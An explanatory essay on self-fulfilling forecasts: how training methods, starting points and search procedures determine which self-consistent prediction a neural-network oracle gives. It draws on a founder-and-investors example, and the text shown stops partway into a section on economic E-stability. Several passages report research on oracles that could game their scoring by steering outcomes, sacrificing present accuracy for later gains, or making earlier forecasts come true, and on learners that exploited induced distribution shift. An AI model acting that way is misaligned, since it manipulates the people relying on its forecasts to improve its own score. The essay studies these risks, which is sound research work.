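# How a neural network's inductive biases choose among self-fulfilling forecasts

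## Self-fulfilling forecasts and the biases of neural networks

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that comes true because people hear it and act on it. For example, a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, depositors withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. If the newspaper had called the bank safe, depositors would have left their money there and that report would have come true too. The two forecasts contradict each other, but either would be correct if published, so the forecaster cannot choose between them by studying the bank more closely.

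The forecaster may be a neural network, a program with many adjustable values, called weights, that training tunes until the program's outputs match past data. If training rewards only accuracy, and two forecasts of the same event would both prove accurate, the reward is the same for either one. The network still outputs a single number, which depends on factors unrelated to the event, such as the random initial values of its weights, its design, or a tendency toward simple patterns. Machine-learning researchers call these influences inductive biases. How they determine the forecast is partly an old problem in social science, discussed first, and partly a newer one in machine learning.

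### Forecasts that move their own target

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast the economy correctly in public, because a forecast with enough authority would change what businesses and households did and so become wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this influence of a prediction on its target "performativity". Their examples show that it can make a prediction either more or less accurate. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. A navigation service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there and fills it.

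Let $p$ be the probability that the forecaster announces, and let $g(p)$ be the probability the event then has, once everyone has heard the announcement and responded. The map $g$ is the reaction function. If nobody responds, $g$ is flat, since the event has the same probability whatever the forecaster announces. Where a confident forecast helps the event along, $g$ slopes upward; where it works against the event, $g$ slopes downward. A forecast is self-consistent when

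$$g(p) = p,$$

that is, when it stays correct after people have heard it. Mathematicians call such a $p$ a fixed point of $g$. On a graph, the fixed points are the places where the curve of $g$ meets the diagonal.

Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They separated private predictions, which nobody hears, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction would still prove right despite its influence. Herbert Simon took up the same question that year for election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both papers rest on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, the curve must start on or above the diagonal at $p=0$ and end on or below it at $p=1$, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If $g$ is continuous (has no jumps), the curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least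 one self-consistent forecast exists.

This is weaker than it may sound, because the forecaster has to know $g$ to announce the right number. Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far the audience will believe the forecast. If the audience trusts it more or less, $g$ changes, and usually the correct number does too. Perdomo (2025) adds in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 proofs gave no efficient way to find such forecasts. He provides an efficient learning procedure that finds them from observed outcomes, without knowing the reaction function, as long as it may randomise its predictions.

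Critics have also questioned the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's view that continuous reaction functions misdescribe social life and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. A jump can carry the curve across the diagonal without touching it. Suppose investors back every company rated below 0.5, which then succeeds with probability 0.9, and desert every company rated 0.5 or higher, which then succeeds with probability 0.1. Then no announced probability is correct. But this requires a downward jump, and if $g$ never falls as $p$ rises, a theorem Alfred Tarski published in 1955 guarantees a fixed point with or without jumps. The objection therefore has little force against self-fulfilling forecasts.

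A more serious gap here is that there may be more than one fixed point. The curve may cross the diagonal, turn back and cross it again, which requires the outcome to react strongly to the forecast. Between any two fixed points the curve rises exactly as much as the diagonal, so its average slope there is 1. If the slope everywhere stays below some fixed ceiling less than 1, there can be only one fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, derive this from a theorem of Banach. A continuous curve that slopes downward throughout also has just one. In the paper's example with several fixed points, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and the self-consistent probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

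So strong a reaction usually comes from imitation. Palacio-Vera models a population of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. A group with a good share of hermits settles into a single stable outcome. In a group of trackers, expectations fulfil themselves, and if everyone believes a forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even where a correct private one is impossible. In the 1980s economists again found that an economy could have several self-consistent states, in models of what they called sunspot equilibria. In these models an irrelevant signal, such as spots on the sun, can determine which state the economy ends up in because people expect it to.

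### The founder and her investors

One example will serve throughout. It comes from Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. A founder asks an oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and how much money arrives and how hard everyone works depend on it. Heitzig's reaction function is

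$$g(p) = p - (p-0.1)(p-0.8)(p-0.9)\left(\tfrac{25}{12}\,p+\tfrac{25}{36}\right).$$

The product in the formula is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so announcing any of those numbers makes it true. The last bracket is there only to keep the curve rising across the whole range, from $g(0)=0.05$ to $g(1)=0.95$. Heitzig also sets a no-information baseline of 0.4, which is the probability of success if the oracle announces nothing.

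That baseline is correct only if the oracle keeps it private. At $p=0.4$, the first three brackets of the formula multiply to $0.3\times(-0.4)\times(-0.5)=0.06$ and the last is about 1.528, so the full product is about 0.092. Announcing 0.4 therefore lowers the founder's chances to about 0.308. If the oracle corrects its forecast to 0.308, the investors react even worse, and the probability drops to 0.227. Announcing 0.227 lowers it to 0.170, and the next correction lowers it to 0.136. The sequence keeps falling in smaller and smaller steps and converges to 0.1.

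This kind of repeated correction can happen without anyone planning it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes an imagined predictor whose operators keep asking it the same question. Each time, its data include its last answer, and it can forecast how people will respond to that answer, so its answers change until it reaches one that stays accurate after people respond to it. Retraining a model on data from its own deployment has much the same effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which retraining converges on a single stable model, and these again limit how strongly the world reacts.

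The fixed point that the corrections reach depends on the slope of $g$. Near a fixed point, each round of correction multiplies a small error by roughly the slope there. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so an announcement that is off by 0.01 leads to a probability that is off by about 0.005, and the next round roughly halves the error again. At 0.9 the slope is about 0.79, so errors shrink more slowly. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so an error of 0.01 grows to about 0.012, then to 0.014, and keeps growing. The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore stable, and the one at 0.8 is not. When the reaction function rises, as it does here, a fixed point is stable if the slope there is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

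The unstable point at 0.8 separates starting forecasts that end at 0.1 from those that end at 0.9. The set of starting forecasts that lead to a given stable point is that point's basin. Two oracles that start at 0.79 and 0.81 differ by an amount no investor would notice, but repeated correction leaves them eighty percentage points apart. Four fifths of all possible starting forecasts, including the baseline of 0.4, are below 0.8 and so belong to the basin of the pessimistic answer, 0.1.

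An unstable forecast can still be accurate, and if the oracle announces exactly 0.8, then 0.8 is correct. The instability matters only when something disturbs the forecast and someone then corrects it. An oracle that computes its answer in one pass, with no rounds of correction, may have no particular reason to avoid 0.8 or favour the larger basin.

The standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its true belief. For example, the quadratic penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not. A forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, and 0.25 for reporting either 0.5 or 0.9. Reporting the true belief minimizes the expected penalty, provided that the report does not affect whether it rains.

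The founder's case does not meet that condition, so the guarantee does not hold. If the oracle announces 0, her real chance is 0.05 and the expected penalty is 0.05, which is lower than the 0.09 for the accurate announcement of 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule (one that only honesty optimises), not just the quadratic penalty, there are reaction functions under which the best-scoring report is not self-consistent, even though a self-consistent one exists. If the oracle gives only self-consistent answers, the quadratic penalty ranks 0.8 worst, with an expected penalty of 0.16, but does not separate 0.1 from 0.9, which both have an expected penalty of 0.09.

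### What the data leave open

The second idea has nothing to do with self-fulfilment. Take three data points: at $x=0$, 1 and 2 the measured value $y$ is 0, 1 and 2. The line $y=x$ passes through all three. So does every curve of the form

$$y = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2),$$

whatever the number $c$, because the added term is zero at each of the three points. At $x=3$ the candidates part company. The line gives 3, the curve with $c=1$ gives 9, and the curve with $c=-1$ gives −3. A learner that has seen only the three points must still produce some value at $x=3$, and the data cannot supply it.

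A learner's inductive bias is everything about it, apart from its data, that makes it settle on one solution among those that fit the data equally well. In the crudest form, the designer allows only straight lines. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) instead recommends a soft bias, which rules nothing out but penalizes some solutions more than others. In the paper's main illustration, the learner may use high powers of $x$, but the penalty multiplies the square of each coefficient by a number that grows with the power. If this multiplier grows tenfold with each power, the straight line above has a penalty of 10 and the curve with $c=1$ has a penalty of 1,990. The candidate with the lowest penalty has $c$ at about −0.01 and gives 2.94 at $x=3$. That is close to the line's value, and different multipliers would have given a slightly different number. Other biases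 come from a network's architecture. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, treats a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture, because it reuses the same weights across the image.

One sort of inductive bias has a particularly clean mathematical form. A simplicity prior weights hypotheses, before any data arrive, so that those with shorter descriptions count for more. The best-known version goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) writes the resulting probability of a string of binary digits $x$ as a sum over all programs $q$ whose output begins with $x$,

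$$P(x) = \sum_{q} 2^{-|q|},$$

where $|q|$ is the length of the program in bits. Each bit saved doubles a program's weight. *Randomness* gives the intuition: if one writes programs by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular program of 20 bits turns up with probability $2^{-20}$.

Suppose a machine has printed 01 fifty times. A 20-bit program prints 01 for ever, while a 30-bit program prints 01 fifty times and then only zeros. Both fit the hundred digits. The simplicity prior gives the first program $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the second, so someone considering only these two hypotheses would expect the pattern to continue with a probability of about 99.9%. This preference comes entirely from program length, which depends on the programming language, so a language in which the second program was shorter would reverse it. Nobody can compute the full prior, since it sums over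 infinitely many programs. Trained networks may still resemble it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) draws the parallel because networks also leave every hypothesis open in principle while favouring simple ones exponentially.

A network's training can leave its answer to the founder's question open, just as the three points leave the value at $x=3$ open. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein consider an oracle that learns from historical records, in which its own predictions never influenced anything. Many different policies fit those records equally well and behave differently only after deployment, when people start to act on the oracle's answers. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, and the paper asks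 how such an oracle chooses between two valid predictions.

Checking the forecasts against outcomes does not reveal the choice. Suppose a thousand founders are in the same position. If the oracle tells each of them 0.1, about a hundred succeed, and if it tells each of them 0.9, about nine hundred do. Both forecasts match their outcomes, so an auditor who saw only one of these records would conclude, as Perdomo remarks of such cases, that the predictor was very good and had no influence on the outcomes. Heitzig regards any choice between the two answers as acting on the founder's world for reasons the founder's question did not supply, and would rather the oracle reported a set of values than a single number. When a network has to give one number, the open questions are what decides between 0.1 and 0.9 and whether it matters what decides.

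## When training leaves several accurate forecasts tied

Whether the founder's oracle faces a tie between 0.1 and 0.9 depends on whether its forecasts affected the outcomes in the training data and, if they did, whether the training procedure gave it credit for that effect.

### Training on past data

Suppose the developers train the network on records of past startups whose investors never saw a forecast, and 40% of the companies resembling the founder's succeeded. The network could learn to estimate how often such companies succeed when no forecast is announced. It could instead learn to estimate how investors would react to each possible forecast and search for a self-consistent one, starting at 0 and correcting upward. A third policy would do the same search but start at 1 and correct downward. In the records nobody reacts to the network's output, so the reaction function is flat at 0.4,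 and all three policies output 0.4.

The three policies therefore have the same expected log loss on these companies, about 0.673 nats. Log loss is a standard penalty for training networks that output probabilities. A forecast $p$ has a loss of $-\ln p$ nats if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ nats if it does not. More records of the same kind would not separate the policies, because all three give the same forecast on every record. Their forecasts differ only when investors start to read them. The first policy then forecasts 0.4, and the founder's real chance falls to about 0.308. The second forecasts 0.1 and the third 0.9, and in both cases the founder's real chance matches the forecast.

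Hudson and Treutlein describe other differences that past data leave open. One policy makes each forecast as accurate as possible and ignores all the others. Another maximises total accuracy over every forecast the oracle will ever make, so it might give a worse answer today to get easier questions tomorrow. Oracles can also differ in whether they aim to forecast well at the time or to turn out to be right. An oracle that aims to turn out to be right would use any later chance to affect the outcome to make its earlier forecast come true. Historical records contain no such chances, so the loss is the same for both aims.

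A network trained like this might not take its audience into account at all. The post *thoughts on safety in predictive learning* argues that nothing in gradient descent pushes a learner that only ever predicts existing data to represent the effects of its own computation on the outside world. (Gradient descent is the usual training method, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.) If that is right, the oracle announces 0.4, and there is no tie, but the forecast is wrong by nine percentage points. One reply in the discussion is that the network might start to model such effects for some other reason that training does reward. A plausible reason is that historical records contain many forecasts made by other people. To predict what happened after a central bank published its inflation forecast, a network has to learn how people respond to forecasts.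 It may then apply this knowledge to its own forecasts, though past data do not determine whether it would.

### Training on outcomes that the forecasts influenced

Many predictors keep learning after deployment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. Borrowers with a high predicted risk may get higher interest rates, which make them more likely to default. If the bank then retrains its model on those defaults, the model learns from outcomes it helped cause.

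The effect of this on the founder's oracle takes only a little calculus. Suppose the oracle announces $p$, and let the outcome $y$ be 1 if she succeeds and 0 if she fails. The quadratic penalty is $(y-p)^2$. Ordinary training takes $y$ as a recorded number and calculates how the penalty would change if $p$ were slightly different, which gives the derivative $2(p-y)$. Since $y$ equals 1 with probability $g(p)$, the derivative is $2(p-g(p))$ on average. With a small step size $\eta$, the average update is

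$$p_{\text{new}} = p + 2\eta\,\big(g(p)-p\big).$$

Training can settle only on a self-consistent forecast, where $g(p)=p$. With log loss, the derivative is $(p-g(p))/(p(1-p))$, which is zero at the same points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same result for a wide class of strictly proper scoring rules and any number of outcomes.

The calculation leaves out the fact that a different announcement would have produced different outcomes. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, after an instruction in machine-learning software that treats a quantity as constant when computing derivatives. Nobody has to add the instruction on purpose here, because the outcome reaches the training procedure as a plain number in a data file. Including the influence would mean differentiating the whole expected penalty, with $g(p)$ changing along with $p$:

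$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[g(p)(1-p)^2+(1-g(p))\,p^2\Big] = 2\big(p-g(p)\big) + g'(p)\,(1-2p).$$

The stop-gradient removes the second term on the right, and including that term can reverse the direction of training. At $p=0.7$ in the founder's case, the first term is about 0.05, so ordinary training lowers the forecast and keeps lowering it until it reaches 0.1. The second term is about −0.53, so training that includes it raises the forecast instead and keeps raising it until it reaches 1, where the founder's real chance is 0.95.

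Repeated retraining also ignores the forecast's influence on the outcome, but it changes the forecast in larger steps. The developers deploy a model, collect the outcomes, fit a new model to them as well as they can, and deploy that one. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best fit to outcomes that occur with probability $g(p)$ is $g(p)$. Each round therefore replaces $p$ with $g(p)$, the same correction that was repeated to take the founder's forecast from 0.4 down to 0.1.

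Perdomo and colleagues (2020), who brought this problem into machine learning, gave names to the two possible targets of training. Write $L(p,q)$ for the expected loss from announcing $p$ when the event has probability $q$. A forecast $p_S$ is performatively stable, and a forecast $p_O$ performatively optimal, if

$$p_S \in \arg\min_p L\big(p,\,g(p_S)\big), \qquad p_O \in \arg\min_p L\big(p,\,g(p)\big).$$

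A stable forecast is the best response to the outcomes it produces. An optimal forecast has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on its own outcomes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in general neither property implies the other, and that stability is much easier to verify. Verifying stability only requires checking one forecast against its own outcomes, whereas verifying optimality requires knowing what would have happened under every other forecast.

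Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is self-consistent, so 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all performatively stable, even though 0.8 is an unstable fixed point. Random variation in individual outcomes pushes the forecast away from 0.8, so in practice this kind of training ends at 0.1 or 0.9. The average update is zero at both, and an oracle that announces 0.1 gets no signal from its training that 0.9 would also have been accurate.

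Oesterheld and colleagues measure a predictor's regret, which is how much better it would have scored by reporting the true probabilities of the outcomes that its own forecasts brought about. They show that, under some technical conditions, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if the average forecasting error does. An oracle that switched between the two accurate forecasts, announcing 0.1 in some years and 0.9 in others, would have no regret in any year.

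The argument covers only the points where training settles, and it may never settle. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is self-consistent, since any number above 70% leads to a risk of 20% and any other number leads to 90%. Gradient descent would keep pushing the forecast back and forth across the threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also gives a case with no stable point. Neither case is a tie, because a tie needs at least two self-consistent forecasts. Many real predictors are more like the hospital example than the founder example. School districts forecast which students will fail to graduate so that they can help them, so a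 forecast of failure tends to make failure less likely.

A second limitation is that the derivation assumes training can adjust the founder's forecast without affecting any other. In a real network, the same weights produce forecasts for thousands of companies, so training may stop at a point where the errors on different companies cancel out but no single forecast is exactly self-consistent. A larger network has more capacity to correct each error separately.

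At the opposite extreme, every forecast can be self-consistent, so that the reaction function coincides with the diagonal. The post *predictors as agents* considers a generative model, which outputs a sample of what might happen instead of a probability. Suppose people act on the sample and make it come true. If the model outputs future A 70% of the time and future B 30% of the time, A then happens 70% of the time, so the new data match the model and training does not favor either future. The post originally argued that such a model would steer the world toward whichever future was easier to predict, but its author later withdrew the argument for this reason. If the model predicts the details of A badly, training improves those details but does not raise the share of B. The shares may still drift, though data from elsewhere can limit this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that retraining generative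 models on their own output converges if that output makes up a small enough part of the training data.

### Choosing forecasts by their score

Some training procedures do give a forecaster credit for its influence. A table in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates methods that retrain until they reach a stable point from those that estimate how the model's influence affects the loss and minimise that loss directly. The second group can be slow, because developers may have to deploy several models for each update and wait for people to react. Reinforcement learning can also give credit for influence, without anyone modelling the reaction. In policy gradients, a common version, the oracle tries different announcements, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. The score already includes each announcement's effect on the outcome.

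With this kind of training, self-consistent forecasts can differ in value. Hudson and Treutlein give an example with two possible outcomes, A and B. If the oracle announces 80% for A and 20% for B, those become the true probabilities. If it announces 30% for A and 70% for B, those do. The expected log losses are

$$-0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2\approx 0.50, \qquad -0.3\ln 0.3-0.7\ln 0.7\approx 0.61.$$

Both forecasts are perfectly accurate. The first costs less only because it leads to a world in which the outcome is less uncertain.

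A score maximiser picks the report with the highest expected score, counting the report's own effect on the event, so it chooses 80/20 over 30/70. A truthful reporter outputs the probability it has computed, without comparing expected scores. Because the probability of A depends on the report, both 80% and 30% are truthful answers, and the reporter needs some other tie-breaker. Training on past data cannot tell the two policies apart, because they give identical answers when the report does not affect the event. Hudson and Treutlein still think there is some reason to expect the truthful policy, because it is simpler.

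For the founder, the score does not settle the matter either. At 0.1 the expected log loss is

$$-0.1\ln 0.1-0.9\ln 0.9\approx 0.325,$$

and at 0.9 it is the same sum with the terms in the opposite order. As under the quadratic penalty, 0.8 does worse (about 0.500), and a score maximiser that considers only self-consistent forecasts still has to choose between 0.1 and 0.9. This happens with any scoring rule that treats success and failure alike, whenever two self-consistent forecasts are equally far from one half. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run has the same tie.

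Exact symmetry of this kind must be rare outside textbook examples, but a near-tie can be almost as hard to break. If the upper forecast were 0.89 instead of 0.9, its expected log loss would be about 0.347, which is 0.021 higher than the loss at 0.1. The loss on a single outcome varies far more than that, so developers who estimated the two losses from real startups would need roughly 7,500 founders under each forecast before the expected gap was twice its standard error. For Hudson and Treutlein's two forecasts, about 150 outcomes under each would be enough.

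A score maximiser can often do better than a self-consistent forecast by announcing a probability more extreme than the true one. In the founder's case, the best announcements under the quadratic penalty are 0 and 1, which also tie. Log loss breaks that tie. The best low announcement is about 0.02, with a loss of 0.255, and the best high one is about 0.975, with a loss of 0.232. A score maximiser trained with log loss would therefore favour the founder's success, while one trained with the quadratic penalty would favour neither outcome. The developers might have chosen the penalty for purely technical reasons.

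### Small steps and wide searches

Gradient descent and a search over many random settings of the weights can end at different forecasts even when both select for low loss. Hudson and Treutlein do not specify a reaction function for their example, so suppose that 0.3 and 0.8 are both stable fixed points for outcome A and that 0.6 separates their basins. If an oracle starts with a forecast of 0.5, A happens less than half the time. Gradient descent lowers the forecast, which makes A rarer, and the process ends at 0.3 with a loss of 0.61. Each update depends only on outcomes near the current forecast. The oracle never announces 0.8, so the lower loss there has no effect on its training.

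Suppose the developers instead draw a thousand random settings of the weights, deploy each for a while, record its loss and keep the best. Some of those settings produce forecasts close to 0.8, and their losses are lower than that of any setting that produces a forecast of 0.3. A commenter on *predictors as agents* makes this distinction, and another commenter supports it with a worked example. In that example, the forecast starts at 0.5 and repeatedly moves 1% of the way toward the answer that a million simulated outcomes support. It is 0.505 after the first step and has settled close to 1 after about ten thousand. A different stable answer has a lower expected loss, but the procedure moves away from it from the start.

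The random search has this effect only if it scores each setting on outcomes which that setting produced. Developers more often collect data under one deployed model and then look for the weights that best fit those data. Even an exhaustive search then finds $g(p)$ for the deployed forecast $p$, just as a round of retraining would. The result therefore depends on both which outcomes the procedure uses to score each candidate and how widely it searches. Gradient descent is still a local search even when the gradient includes the forecast's influence on the outcome. With the quadratic penalty, it takes the founder's forecast to 0 from any starting point below about 0.56 and to 1 from any point above.

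Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the difference. Their learners predicted two random numbers, both zero on average, and were penalized by squared error, so the best prediction for each was 0. But if a learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stopped varying on the next step, which made it easier to predict. With plain gradient descent, learners almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring ones. In large populations, learners often exploited it, although the penalty was unchanged.

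Those learners gave up accuracy on one prediction to make a later one easier, so the test did not involve a choice between self-consistent forecasts. It does show that selection outside the main training loop can reward a model for influencing outcomes even when the gradient does not. Developers routinely select this way when they train several versions of a model and keep the one that performs best. If they measure performance after deployment, the comparison includes each version's effect on the world. Hudson lists economic competition as another source of the same pressure, because customers tend to keep the forecasting service with the better record.

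In a companion experiment, Krueger and colleagues found that training designed to ignore a program's influence on its later rewards can still credit that influence, even without an outer round of selection. The program repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, and its training counted only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. They trained it with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. In three of five runs, the program went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous move too, so Q-learning credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had earned.

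### Ties without self-awareness

None of this requires the oracle to be self-aware. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes another case, in which a predictor treats a certain forecasting program as one more object in the world and has learned that the program's forecasts come true. The predictor can correct a draft forecast until it is self-consistent without recognising that it is itself that program.

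The forecaster doesn't have to account for its own influence either. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle trained to answer as though nobody will read its answer, and that both companies ask about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own effect on the market but accounts for the effect of the other's forecast. If they were asked about the founder instead, each would keep correcting its forecast in response to the other's, and any forecast they agreed on would have to be one of her three self-consistent ones.

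The same thing can happen with human forecasters in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the odds serve as a public forecast. In a simplified model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the market's forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, and a scoring rule pays each trader. A trader with 1% of the weight has almost no reason to misreport. Under the quadratic rule, if the reaction function has a slope of 1.3 at the market's forecast, that trader's best report differs from the true probability by at most 0.65 percentage points. If all the traders are this small, the market's forecast at equilibrium is close to self-consistent. In the founder's case, it could be near 0.1 or near 0.9, even if no trader wanted to move it or could move it noticeably.

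An oracle could break ties by choosing the answer that would make its later forecasts more accurate. Hudson and Treutlein call that possibility dangerous but find it hard to see how training would produce an oracle that ignores the future except when breaking ties. They think it much more likely that an oracle would output the first fixed point it found or, if it knew of several, the one with the highest expected accuracy. In the founder's case, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected accuracy, so her forecast would depend on which one the oracle's search reached first.

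## The view that the choice is an accident of starting point and search

If the founder's forecast depends only on which fixed point the oracle's search reaches first, nothing in the oracle has to favour either 0.1 or 0.9. The random initial weights or the order in which a program tries possible answers could determine the result, though neither has anything to do with startups.

### How a forecast can settle without a goal

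Oesterheld and colleagues argue for this view with a game. One player chooses the report $p$, and the other chooses $q$, the probability that the oracle's model of the world assigns to the event. The first player gets the best expected score by setting $p$ equal to $q$, and the second by setting $q$ equal to $g(p)$. If they move at the same time, the equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone, are exactly the points where $p=q=g(p)$. These are the self-consistent forecasts.

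Suppose both players are at 0.1. The first player can check whether reporting 0.9 would score better while the event's probability stays at 0.1, and it would not. It never checks what would happen if the probability also moved to 0.9, so neither player compares the two fixed points. If the first player moved first and knew how the second would respond, it would make that comparison and act as a score maximiser. Without the comparison, Oesterheld and colleagues conclude, the choice depends on initialisation and on the details of the procedure for finding a fixed point. They expect an oracle that works this way to be safer than a score maximiser, because it reports what it believes and does not pick the fixed point to serve a goal.

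Hudson and Treutlein imagine an oracle whose model of the world includes the machine it runs on, although the oracle does not recognise that machine as itself. To predict the startup's future, the oracle has to predict what the machine will announce, so it simulates the machine, which in turn runs its own simulation. The oracle outputs a fixed point of this recursion. They worry that nobody knows which fixed point it will be, but think it may be safer than one the oracle selected to serve some objective.

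Computers are finite, so the recursion has to stop. In a scenario from *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, the innermost simulation runs out of computing power and crashes. The layer around it predicts what happens after a crash, the next layer predicts what happens once people hear that prediction, and so on. Each layer is one round of correction. If a crash means that the founder's investors hear no forecast, the innermost prediction is the baseline of 0.4, and the fifth layer's is about 0.136. More computing power would bring the answer closer to 0.1 but never move it to 0.9, because the crash left the starting point in the lower basin.

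A forecast can also settle on a fixed point when no part of the software looks for one. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of someone who often asks a predictor what they are going to do, and tends to do it if they can work out how. The predictions make this person's behaviour slightly more regular, the predictor learns the more regular pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together they reach a fixed point that neither was searching for. Demski adds that the predictions that work best as suggestions are especially likely to stick. The process therefore favours forecasts that are easy to act out, even though it has no goal.

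### The founder's odds under different searches

If the oracle's first forecast is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, repeated correction ends at 0.1 in 80% of runs and at 0.9 in the other 20%, because the basins meet at 0.8. But networks' first forecasts are rarely spread so evenly. A network that outputs a probability usually computes an unrestricted number, called a logit, and then converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Small random weights make the logit close to 0, which gives a forecast close to 0.5. A forecast above 0.8 requires a logit above $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the initial logit varies between networks with a standard deviation of 1, about 8% of them start that high. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 0.3% do, and if the first forecast is always very near 0.5, every run ends at 0.1.

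Developers who first train on past data remove even this variation. The network then starts from the baseline of 0.4 whatever its initial weights, and it too goes to 0.1 once it learns from outcomes it influences. Heitzig notes the same weakness in one of his own proposals, whose answer can depend on which basin the baseline falls into.

The search procedure matters as much as the starting point. Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, draws the tangent to the gap $g(p)-p$ at the current forecast and moves to the point where the tangent reaches zero. From 0.5 it moves to 0.969, 0.924 and 0.905, and settles at 0.9. A cruder method tries random forecasts until one is within 0.001 of the probability it would bring about. Its chance of stopping near a given fixed point is proportional to $1/|1-g'(p)|$, which is large where the curve stays close to the diagonal. For the founder,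 this chance is largest at 0.8.

| Search procedure | Where the founder's forecast ends |
|---|---|
| Repeated correction from 0.5 | 0.1 every time |
| Repeated correction from a uniformly random start | 0.1 in 80% of runs, 0.9 in 20% |
| Newton's method from 0.5 | 0.9 every time |
| Random guesses until one fits to within 0.001 | near 0.8 in 47% of runs, 0.9 in 38%, 0.1 in 15% |

All four procedures search only for self-consistency. Repeated correction essentially never ends at 0.8, but random guessing ends there more often than anywhere else because it doesn't depend on stability. Nobody knows which of these procedures, if any, resembles what a large trained network does internally to produce a forecast. The basins therefore give the odds for only one kind of search, and the 80% isn't an estimate of the probability that a real oracle would be pessimistic.

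Chance can also affect the forecast after the starting point is set. Suppose the oracle announces the share of past founders who succeeded, including one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The forecast begins at 0.5 in every run and updates after each founder. The first founder succeeds with probability 0.417. In about 16% of runs the first four all succeed, which raises the forecast to 5/6, or 0.833, above the threshold. The forecast may later fall below the threshold again, but each new outcome moves the average less than the one before, so a few early successes can determine the later forecasts.

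### Arbitrary, random and unpredictable

Calling the choice an "accident" can mean that it is arbitrary, random or unpredictable, and a choice can have one of these properties without having all three. It is arbitrary if nothing in the question, the data or the training objective favours it over the alternatives, random if it varies between runs of the same procedure, and unpredictable if nobody can work it out beforehand.

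The network that always starts at 0.5 and corrects its forecast exactly will reach 0.1 every time, and anyone who knows $g$ and the starting point can calculate this in advance. The choice is still arbitrary, because starting at 0.5 is no reason to think that 0.1 is a better answer for the founder than 0.9. This is true even if the developers have a good reason for starting there, such as smoother training.

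Drawing a new starting point for each run makes the choice random. The result of a single run can't be predicted before the draw, but the long-run frequencies can. A finished network with fixed weights may give the same answer each time, so its choice is no longer random, but nobody may be able to tell from the weights what the answer will be. Running the network would reveal it, preferably before investors see the forecast. Only measurement can show whether training a second copy from a new seed would change the answer.

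The argument from Oesterheld and colleagues' game supports only the claim that the choice is arbitrary. Hudson and Treutlein's remark that nobody knows which fixed point the oracle will reach is about unpredictability, and better tools could make the outcome predictable without giving the oracle any goal. So showing that networks break a particular tie the same way every time, or working out the answer in advance, would not by itself refute the accident view. Refuting it would require finding something that favours one fixed point because of that fixed point's own properties.

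### The same question in economics

Economists met this problem decades ago. In their models, an economy is in a rational expectations equilibrium when people's forecasts are right on average, given that everyone acts on them. This equilibrium is a fixed point, and some economies have several. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja studied what happens when people don't know the equilibrium and have to estimate it from data. They consider an equilibrium reasonable if these learners return to it after small errors.

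Economists call this test expectational stability, or E-stability. Let $T$ be the map from what people believe about the economy to what then happens in it. *Adaptive Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Evans, lets beliefs $\theta$ move toward what they produce,

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau} = T(\theta)-\theta,$$

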